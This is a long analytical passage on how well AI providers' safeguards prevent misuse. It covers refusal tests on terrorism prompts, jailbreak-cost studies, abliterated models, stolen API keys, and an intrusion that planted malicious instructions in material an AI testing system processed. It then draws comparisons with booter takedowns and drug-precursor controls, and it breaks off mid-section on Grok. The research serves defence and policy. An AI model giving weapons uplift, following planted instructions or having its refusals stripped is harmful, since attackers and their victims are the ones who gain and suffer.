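Outsiders can test a model's answers more easily than its provider's monitoring. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026) reports a test of answers that the London-based non-profit funded itself. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, four of them closed. The English prompts were based on 26 of the 151 terrorist uses of AI it had identified. Each prompt was a single question, with no follow-up and no attempt to get round a refusal.

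The 27 models tested refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway. Around a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what they could easily find by searching the web. The testers judged this by running equivalent searches, collecting what a competent person could find in a similar time and grading the difference, which makes it a real test of uplift. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. An attacker with a useful answer would still have much left to do to complete an attack.

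When the testers changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research and kept the technical content identical, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Some increase is reasonable, since real researchers do ask such questions. But a model on its own can't check whether the user is telling the truth, so a terrorist can more than double the chance of getting help by lying in one sentence. A provider can partly address this by verifying its users.

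Refusal rates also varied by weapon. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected the guns and explosives that terrorists already use to kill thousands of people a year. The test results support his claim about guns but not about explosives.

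Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. The test included only four closed models, too few to conclude much about closed models in general. But Falcon3's result shows that a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse well.

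But someone can remove that training. Two abliterated models (models with their refusals removed) complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and a terrorist could try to remove Falcon3's refusals in the same way. The test therefore weakens the claim that closed models give safer answers, but supports the claim that someone needs to keep control of the model.

Tech Against Terrorism's results don't show what the providers of hosted models would have done next. A provider might have flagged the account, banned the user, called the police or done nothing. Tech Against Terrorism regards the results as a minimum because a real attacker could ask follow-up questions. That is surely true of a model on the attacker's own computer, but it is less certain for a hosted model, because each further question gives the provider another chance to notice.

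CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots on requests from apparent teenagers planning violence. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that Claude refused in 68% of responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the plans. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* cautions that the findings seem limited in scope and statistical rigour. Even so, most of the chatbots helped, although they all came from identifiable companies. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told CNN that the companies would know about such problems but had not necessarily invested in preventing them.

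### What it takes to get past the best safeguards

Simple questions don't show how well a safeguard holds up against an expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's expert testers needed about 40 times as much effort to find a "universal" jailbreak for the newer model, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the increase as from minutes to several hours.

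This was in biology, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI found that protection elsewhere varied greatly with the provider, the type of request and whether the model had open weights. Its experts also found weaknesses in every system they tested. AISI cautions that getting a model to comply may not indicate real danger, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

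Attack methods have also improved since then. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could find universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. But few would-be attackers have AISI's expertise, and a safeguard that takes specialists hours to break may stop most other people.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research group FAR.AI in July, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did break xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost of $14,000 might deter an angry person acting alone, but not a state or a successful criminal gang. The provider might also notice the attempts,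 which would raise the real cost, but this kind of test can't show how often that would happen.

Known providers have the means to protect their models, but some make more use of those means than others. All four of these companies are well known, run their own models and have assets that a court could seize, yet two had much weaker protection. In July 2026, when Moonshot still controlled access to Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart assessed the model's hacking abilities. They found that it trailed the leading American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

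### What experts expect safeguards to do about biological risk

None of these tests measures how many attacks safeguards prevent. Nobody can count the prevented attacks of the rarest and worst kinds, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the safeguards' effect. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 survey by Bridget Williams and colleagues, did this for human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths. Of its 46 experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The survey also included 22 generalist forecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions.

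The questions were about the risk in 2028. Participants considered thirteen possible advances in AI one by one. They then imagined that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and estimated the risk with and without safeguards.

| Situation in 2028 | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
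| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

On these medians, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly 90%. But the safeguards include screening of DNA orders as well as controls on AI models, so the figure doesn't show what AI providers could achieve alone. The experts were also told to assume these measures were in place, so their estimates don't measure how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters work.

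The estimates are informed opinion, and such opinion has been wrong in both directions. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters overestimated how well people using AI would do in the randomised laboratory trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI models would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

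For the trial, the researchers had removed the biological safeguards from some of the models, so safeguards alone can't explain why AI helped so little. But the models dated from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. In their first estimates, a quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter had put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

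## Whether people who are turned away give up or use another model

A provider can catch most misusers and still prevent little harm if the people it turns away carry out the same plan with another tool. Criminologists call this displacement. How much displacement matters depends on how many people switch and how well the substitute works.

### A formula for the harm averted

A simple estimate needs four numbers:

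- d is the share of would-be misusers who never try, because they expect the provider to refuse or report them.
- b is the share of the remaining attempts that the provider blocks.
- s is the share of those stopped, in either way, who go elsewhere.
- q is the share of the intended harm that they still achieve there.

Harm averted = [d + (1 − d)b] × (1 − sq)

The first part is the share of misusers whom the provider stops. The second is the share of the harm those people would have caused that never happens. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

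| Situation | d | b | s | q | Misusers stopped | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half switch, to a slightly worse tool | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 64% | 38% |
| Nearly all switch, to an equally good tool | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 64% | 6% |
| The same, but the provider blocks more | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 91% | 9% |
| Nearly all switch, to a tool half as good | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% | 35% |

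In the first row, the provider deters 10% of misusers and blocks 60% of the rest, so it stops 64%. Half of those switch to another tool and do 80% of the harm they intended, so the provider averts 38% of the intended harm. If nearly everyone can switch to an equally good tool, that figure drops to 6%, and even a large improvement in blocking raises it only to 9%. The quality of the alternatives matters much more, but the provider has little influence over it.

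A good filter can still give a mediocre b, because b covers all of a person's tries, not just one message. If a filter stops 90% of tries and a user makes five independent ones, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Banning the user after the first or second try would raise b a lot.

The formula also gives every misuser equal weight, which probably overstates the harm the provider averts. Suppose the provider stops 90 amateurs, who would each have done one unit of harm, and 10 professionals, who would each have done 100. If the amateurs give up and the professionals switch to an equally good tool, s is 0.1, and the formula gives a 90% reduction in the harm these people do. The actual reduction is 90 units out of 1,090, or about 8%.

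The formula omits some benefits of what a provider does. Information that a provider passes to the police may lead to an arrest after the person has switched to another model, and a warning to other companies may lead them to ban him too. The formula also doesn't count delay as a benefit, even if defenders use the time well. It leaves out harm as well, both what people do before a ban and what they do to get back in, such as stealing a customer's account.

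### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

Providers rarely find out what a user did after a refusal, but OpenAI did in one case. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user worked on "cyber special operations", their term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad.

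In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. She became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- attack her stance on immigration, partly through complaints from fake foreign residents
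- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- turn attention to American tariffs and away from China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia. It also mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts from late October onward on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot.

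Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The posts on X typically got no response. OpenAI thinks it probably missed some of the activity, because the user reported that social networks had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The refusal therefore didn't stop the campaign, and it's hard to say whether the campaign was weaker as a result. In November the operators apparently replaced their hashtag with one in more idiomatic Japanese. ChatGPT might have caught the awkward wording at the start, but better wording would probably not have won them an audience. OpenAI also describes a Russian network called Rybar, one of whose users generated seven tweets with a single prompt. One of the tweets got more than 150,000 views when posted by an account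 with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

The campaign against Takaichi seems to have lacked accounts that real people followed. If so, the social networks were more effective gatekeepers than OpenAI, because operators can replace a language model more easily than they can replace an established following.

OpenAI doesn't know what the operators used instead of ChatGPT. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this claim, and it was about the wider programme, not this campaign in particular. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI doesn't think its own models made them. But the user also said the province had 300 operators, who could have written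 many insulting comments without any model.

OpenAI learned all this only because the user kept coming back to ChatGPT for help with paperwork. A more careful user would have taken that work elsewhere too, and the refusal would have looked like a success. OpenAI would also have learned much less if it had banned the account after the first request, which is a drawback of banning users quickly.

### Operators who stayed with ChatGPT

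Other Chinese operators were still using ChatGPT months later. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. One group, probably run by staff of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so both groups used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

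OpenAI found it ironic that these teams had used American AI to criticise American AI, and wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". ChatGPT may have written more natural English than the models available locally, or the teams may not have had a local model. They also had little reason to leave, since ChatGPT wrote most of what they asked for, though it refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

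OpenAI can see only the operators who use its models, so it can't tell whether these groups were typical or whether most of their colleagues had already moved to DeepSeek or Qwen. The operators may also combine tools. The second group's network probably included fake X accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, but OpenAI found no sign that its models had written those posts.

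Most of the posts from both groups got little or no response. The campaign against Takaichi did about as badly without ChatGPT's help, which suggests that access to it made little difference in any of these cases. These cases give us reason to doubt that refusals prevent much propaganda, but we can infer little from them about hacking or weapons, where the model's ability matters more.

### Stolen keys and fake resellers

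A person Anthropic has banned can also keep using Claude through someone else's account. Businesses connect to hosted models with an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a criminal trade in these keys. Customers often accidentally leave them in public code, websites or phone apps, and thieves search for them on a large scale. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys of all kinds. Thieves sell AI keys through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who use each one until it runs out and then switch to the next.

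A thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks that are billed to its owner. The key also hides the thief, because the provider's records point to the owner. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activist who broke into European political groups went further and mixed requests with the real customer's traffic. An identity check at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because the customer who passed it is genuine.

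Criminals can also cheat the identity checks. One Russian-speaking group directed victims to copies of verification websites. Each victim completed a real identity check through the copy, and the group then took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't say that the group used this method to open AI accounts, but it could presumably work for that too.

These thefts are also limited evidence that criminals prefer hosted models to open-weight models, which they could download for free. Running a downloaded model requires expensive hardware, while a stolen key comes with someone else's computing power, so some thieves may just want the cheapest way to run any good model.

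A fraudulent reseller known as GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. The customers evidently wanted Claude, but if they didn't notice the switch, the other model was good enough for what they were doing, and q for them was close to 1.

The clearest evidence that some criminals want the best hosted models comes from the group that copied the verification sites. It had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. In 2026 it obtained keys for several providers' models by hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. According to Anthropic, the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more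 than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

The group already had working keys, so the prospect of free computing power can't explain why it attacked an industry. It badly wanted a better model. Anthropic seems to have kept control of the unreleased model, although its report would not include a theft it failed to notice.

The trade in stolen keys also creates victims whom the formula leaves out. A company whose key is stolen may have to pay the thief's bill, and investigators may at first suspect it of carrying out the thief's attacks. A provider that closes more accounts will probably increase the demand for stolen ones, so it also needs to detect sudden changes in how a customer's key is used.

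### What terrorists say they use

Unlike providers' reports, interviews with offenders can cover every tool a person used. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Most of these are hosted products. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs an app, so the list doesn't show that anyone ran a model privately.

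Some of them met refusals but didn't necessarily leave. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts among the ways they got round the safeguards, but one former member quoted by ADF Magazine recalled simply asking how to build a bomb and getting a detailed answer. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, whose account Anthropic removed, also stayed after a refusal. When Claude refused his request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

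The groups also paid for hosted models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that over several years one of Boko Haram's two main factions received paid subscriptions, encrypted laptops and advice on getting past restrictions. DW quotes staff of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats (not the Chinese developer of the same name), who saw extremists on Telegram sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Unlike a downloaded file, a subscription leaves a payment record that investigators can follow.

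Extremists therefore seem to like hosted models, but this doesn't mean they would give up if those models refused them reliably. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a finding from November 2026 that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Terrorists who can get plans from hosted models like these don't need to learn how to run a model such as Kimi K3 themselves.

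Juelich interviewed people in summer 2025 and early 2026, after they had already left, so they could know little about the open models released since. None of this research tracks what people did after a provider refused or banned them. To estimate s properly, a researcher would need to do that, perhaps by comparing banned users' later activity on criminal forums with that of similar users who kept their accounts.

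### How good the substitute is

If people move to an open-weight model, the harm they can still do depends partly on how far it trails hosted models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. The lag seems somewhat longer in hacking and varies by test. On short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched one released five months earlier. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 trailed by up to seven months. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

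Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so the model may be further behind in hacking than in general ability. But anyone can still download the older K3.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives a better idea of how much less an attacker can do during the lag than the number of months does. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), published the assessment in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights.

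One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious result was the ability to run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average. K3 never did, although its overall score of 32% beat the 24% of GLM-5.2, the previous best open model.

In the 32-step attack on the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

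These results allow a rough guess at q. If harm were proportional to the success rate on the simulated network, an attacker using K3 could do about 15% as much harm as one using the best closed models. With q at 15% in the earlier illustration, where 90% of the people turned away switch to another model, the provider would avert about 55% of the harm instead of 6%.

But an attacker can try again. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts carried no risk. A real company might notice the second or third attempt. Good defences therefore make a provider's refusals more valuable, because attackers who have to rely on a worse model need more attempts and are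 more likely to be detected.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt on the same network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But cheap attempts help only with tasks that the model can sometimes do. K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 browser flaws, which suggests that some attacks were beyond it in July.

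UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, whereas ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on. The comparison is still right for q, which concerns what a misuser loses by having to use something else. But a hacker choosing a model would compare K3 with Claude with its safeguards on. A weaker model that cooperates may be more useful to him than a stronger one that keeps refusing, so strict safeguards probably increase s.

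q also varies by task and rises over time. For phishing emails it is already close to 1, because small open models write them well enough. For the most advanced hacking it was much lower in July, but it will rise as open models improve. A provider that refuses help with the newest kinds of attack is mostly buying time.

The results for K3 also count against the claim in Uren's (2026) June newsletter that the debate over Mythos was moot. A month later, the best closed models still had a substantial lead. But AISI cautioned that it can't predict from its earlier measurements whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

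### Predictions about the first major attack

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have tried to predict which models terrorists will use. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) offer nine falsifiable predictions about the first major biological, chemical or cyber attack that AI makes possible. They also examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent of her work on Boko Haram.

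Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He expects such an event to involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model that is "poorly safeguarded".

This fits the formula, since determined people will look for the easiest option. It also shows that displacement doesn't require open weights. Someone Claude refuses can try Grok, and FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking through safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among leading models. One careful company therefore prevents less harm than it would if all its competitors were equally careful.

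Casper's prediction is hard to prove wrong, though. If terrorists used a closed model in a successful attack, many people would conclude from the attack itself that the model's safeguards were poor. The prediction would be easier to test if the researchers named the well-protected models in advance. FAR.AI's cost estimates would be a reasonable basis for that list.

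## What gatekeepers in other trades have achieved

AI providers rarely learn what people do after a refusal or a ban. In a few other trades, researchers have counted the harm itself, regardless of who supplied the means, and checked whether it fell when a supplier closed or a warning appeared. The best evidence comes from studies of websites that sell cyberattacks, warnings shown to people heading for illegal sexual images, and the chemicals used to make methamphetamine.

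### Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for as little as $10 to $20 a month. Police believe most customers are minors, and many want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used records from decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. The decoys pick up attacks regardless of which booter sold them, so the count still includes attacks by customers who switch sellers. The researchers modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern in attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 and looked for periods when attacks fell well below that level. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar data to study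 two later waves of police action.

| Action | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | Minimal | – |

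Booters used to advertise in a section of HackForums, a large public forum. Because the forum had a known owner, an FBI agent could phone them, and the owner closed the section after the call. In December 2022 the police also relied on known companies, including Cloudflare and the domain registrar Namecheap, to help suspend booter sites and redirect visitors to a police notice.

Closing many booter sites at once worked better than closing the biggest one, probably because customers had more trouble finding another. Some still moved, and after the FBI's action in 2018, the one large booter still operating ended up with about 60% of the market. But smaller booters sometimes stopped working when too many new customers arrived. AI companies can run short of capacity too, as Moonshot did after unveiling Kimi K3, though a shortage only affects people who need someone else to run the model.

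Of the 48 booters that police closed in December 2022, 25 returned, typically within a day, and all 11 closed the following May also returned. Yet the reopened sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than before. Some operators also moved to registrars outside the United States. American registrars had handled 43 of the 49 domains in the first wave, but only 9 of the 13 in the second. Those numbers are small, but they fit the worry that pressure on known companies sends customers to less cooperative ones.

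PayPal's experience gives more reason for optimism. It closed accounts linked to booters. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one booter, vDOS, which found that only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The site still sold attacks, so a fairly small inconvenience seems to have put most of these people off. However, some of the other 89% may have found a booter that still took PayPal, and vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

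The cheapest measure was a Google advertising campaign that the UK's National Crime Agency ran from December 2017 to June 2018 for a few thousand pounds. The adverts told people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising but stayed flat during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again within a few months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts mostly deterred new customers and did little to change the behaviour of existing ones.

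That is one campaign in one country, and the United States is an imperfect comparison. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested seven later European campaigns against comparison countries. Vu and colleagues describe the effects of the later adverts as mixed and short-term.

The figures for the earlier closures also need some caution. Collier and colleagues found the unusual drops first and then matched them to events in the news, so a match could be a coincidence. One of the deepest drops, 40% for eight weeks, followed the sentencing of the creators of Mirai, a program used for such attacks, when other events may also have disrupted the market. However, the booters' own published totals fell at the same times as the researchers' counts.

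### Warnings on the way to illegal images

A randomised trial avoids the problem of coincidence. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues built a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. When 528 men aged 18 to 32 tried to visit it, the researchers randomly sent some straight to the landing page and first showed the others a warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18.

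Without a warning, 60% of the men tried to enter the site. After a text warning 43% did, and after the same text with an animation 38% did, reductions of 28% and 37%. The men could click past the message, so this is the effect of deterrence alone. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime prevention, rates such warnings as effective based on more than one study.

The trial measured one decision on one site, so it does not show whether a man who turned back gave up for good, returned the next day or looked for the same thing elsewhere. The warning also referred men to Australia's online safety regulator. The thought of an official authority may partly explain the result, and an AI company's own warning might be less effective.

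Pornhub has since used warnings on a far larger scale. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. When someone in Britain searched for one of these terms, a chatbot appeared with a warning that what they were doing was illegal and the details of a confidential service that helps people stop. The foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse images, helped develop the chatbot, which appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023.

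Searches for child abuse material on Pornhub's British site fell significantly over the trial, and most sessions that triggered a warning contained only one banned search. Joel Scanlan, who led the evaluation at the University of Tasmania, concluded in WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* that "the deterrence messages do work". But the slides on the evaluation, *reThink Chatbot*, report that the effect weakened over time and recommend changing the warning page. Users asked for details of the help service 1,656 times, or about once for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared.

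This evidence is weaker than the trial's because Pornhub's records cover only its own site. A person who searched once, read the warning and left might have given up or gone to a site with no warnings, and the records would look the same. OpenAI likewise can't tell whether a user who stops sending messages after a refusal has given up or gone elsewhere. The people most determined to find such images were also the most likely to leave, since a mainstream site that bans their search terms is of little use to them.

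### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Most methamphetamine makers in the 1990s depended on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of ordinary medicines, so chemical suppliers could act as gatekeepers. But some were willing to sell to drug producers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, federal agents seized over 25 tonnes of the two chemicals from three of these companies between May and December 1995. Legitimate suppliers had helped by voluntarily withholding 11 shipments to such companies, totalling 15.5 tonnes.

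Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35% and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months.

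Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change over the same period, so a general decline in drug use is an unlikely explanation, and few users seem to have switched to those drugs. Many therefore used less for a while. Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers have no other supplier was nearly met until traffickers found substitute chemicals and other distributors.

In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed 26 studies of 37 attempts to control drug precursors and judged 14 of the attempts effective. The 1995 case is one of the successes.

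| What authorities did | Attempts | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closed companies that supplied drug makers | 2 | 2 |
| Controlled wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Controlled retail sales | 25 | 7 |

Retail controls, such as limits on how much cold medicine a pharmacy could sell to one person, mostly hindered small producers. These laws in American states led to a 36% drop in the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police found, but one study detected no change in the drug's price or consumption, because Mexican producers supplied the difference. An AI company might similarly ban an impressive number of amateurs with little benefit if a larger source of help remains available.

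The longest-lasting success involved cocaine. In 2006 the United States began to control sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers could substitute for a chemical already under control. The share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the next eight years. Giommoni and colleagues think the effects of chemical controls last longer for cocaine because its makers have fewer alternative chemicals and can't move production as easily. They also want other researchers to confirm results this remarkable, for instance by checking whether cocaine became scarcer in other countries too.

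### Casual and committed offenders

These cases involve casual offenders, who act because the means are at hand and the act seems harmless or legal, and committed offenders, who are motivated enough to accept some trouble and risk. Many booter customers are casual. They often believe that buying an attack is legal, and only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy or other service that hides the visitor's address.

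Warnings work mainly on casual offenders, because they correct a false belief or make someone stop and think. They should therefore help with AI misuse that many people try on impulse, such as a pupil making a fake nude image of a classmate. They do little to stop the former Boko Haram members Juelich interviewed, who knew they were breaking the law and kept trying after refusals.

The methamphetamine shortage greatly reduced the number of users, even though many were presumably addicted, because people couldn't get the drug or afford it. Scarcity can therefore stop people whom warnings don't, but a single AI provider can't create it.

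Driving away casual offenders is still worth something. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), by Cambridge researchers who study booters, argues that if these became niche services for committed criminals, "that alone would be a win". That is reasonable when large numbers of teenagers cause most of the harm, but much less comforting for biological weapons, where nearly all the expected harm comes from a few committed people.

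AI providers could measure their own effect on casual misusers fairly easily. A company could randomly give some users a plain refusal and others a refusal with a warning about the law, then count how many in each group tried again. To find out whether users went elsewhere, researchers would need something like the decoy machines, which record harm from every source. They could, for example, set up decoy email accounts and see whether the accounts received less phishing after a large round of bans.

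### Chemicals run out, but downloaded models do not

A methamphetamine maker needs a new delivery of chemicals for every batch, so a shortage soon affects existing producers. Booter customers likewise need a working site each time they attack someone. Hosted AI models fit this pattern because cutting off a user's access to Claude stops their next request, even after months of successful misuse.

Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need to go back to the supplier, and because models can be copied, a single lapse is much more serious. A chemical company that mistakenly fills one in a hundred orders from criminals lets through 1% of the chemicals they ask for, but one published copy of a model can supply everyone who wants it.

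This difference is smaller in practice because most users of a model as large as K3 still depend on rented hardware, which they need repeatedly, as drug makers need chemicals. Authorities could put similar pressure on the companies that supply the hardware, but should expect some customers to move abroad, as methamphetamine production moved to Mexico.

An old model also becomes less useful for some purposes. Software companies repair the flaws it can exploit, so a hacker will eventually want a newer model, which its developer can decide not to publish. A fraudster has less need to upgrade, since a model that writes convincing phishing emails today will probably still do so in five years.

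Controls on drug-making chemicals and bans by AI providers both tend to lose their effect, at broadly similar speeds. The methamphetamine market took four to eighteen months to recover, and open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. But traffickers had to find new chemicals and suppliers, at some expense and risk of arrest, while a user Anthropic has banned can wait for Moonshot or another developer to publish a better model.

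## What public pressure has made named companies do

The case for a known provider depends on the idea that public exposure makes a company act, because outsiders know whom to blame and the company has something to lose. Three episodes from 2026 test this idea. People used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, OpenAI had to explain why it never reported a user who went on to commit a mass shooting, and Hugging Face faced questions about altered models on its site.

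### Grok in January 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Grok into Musk's social network X. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X users got a feature on 29 December 2025 that let them alter photos of real people. A user could take a picture from a stranger's post, tell Grok to undress the person and publish the result on the same site.

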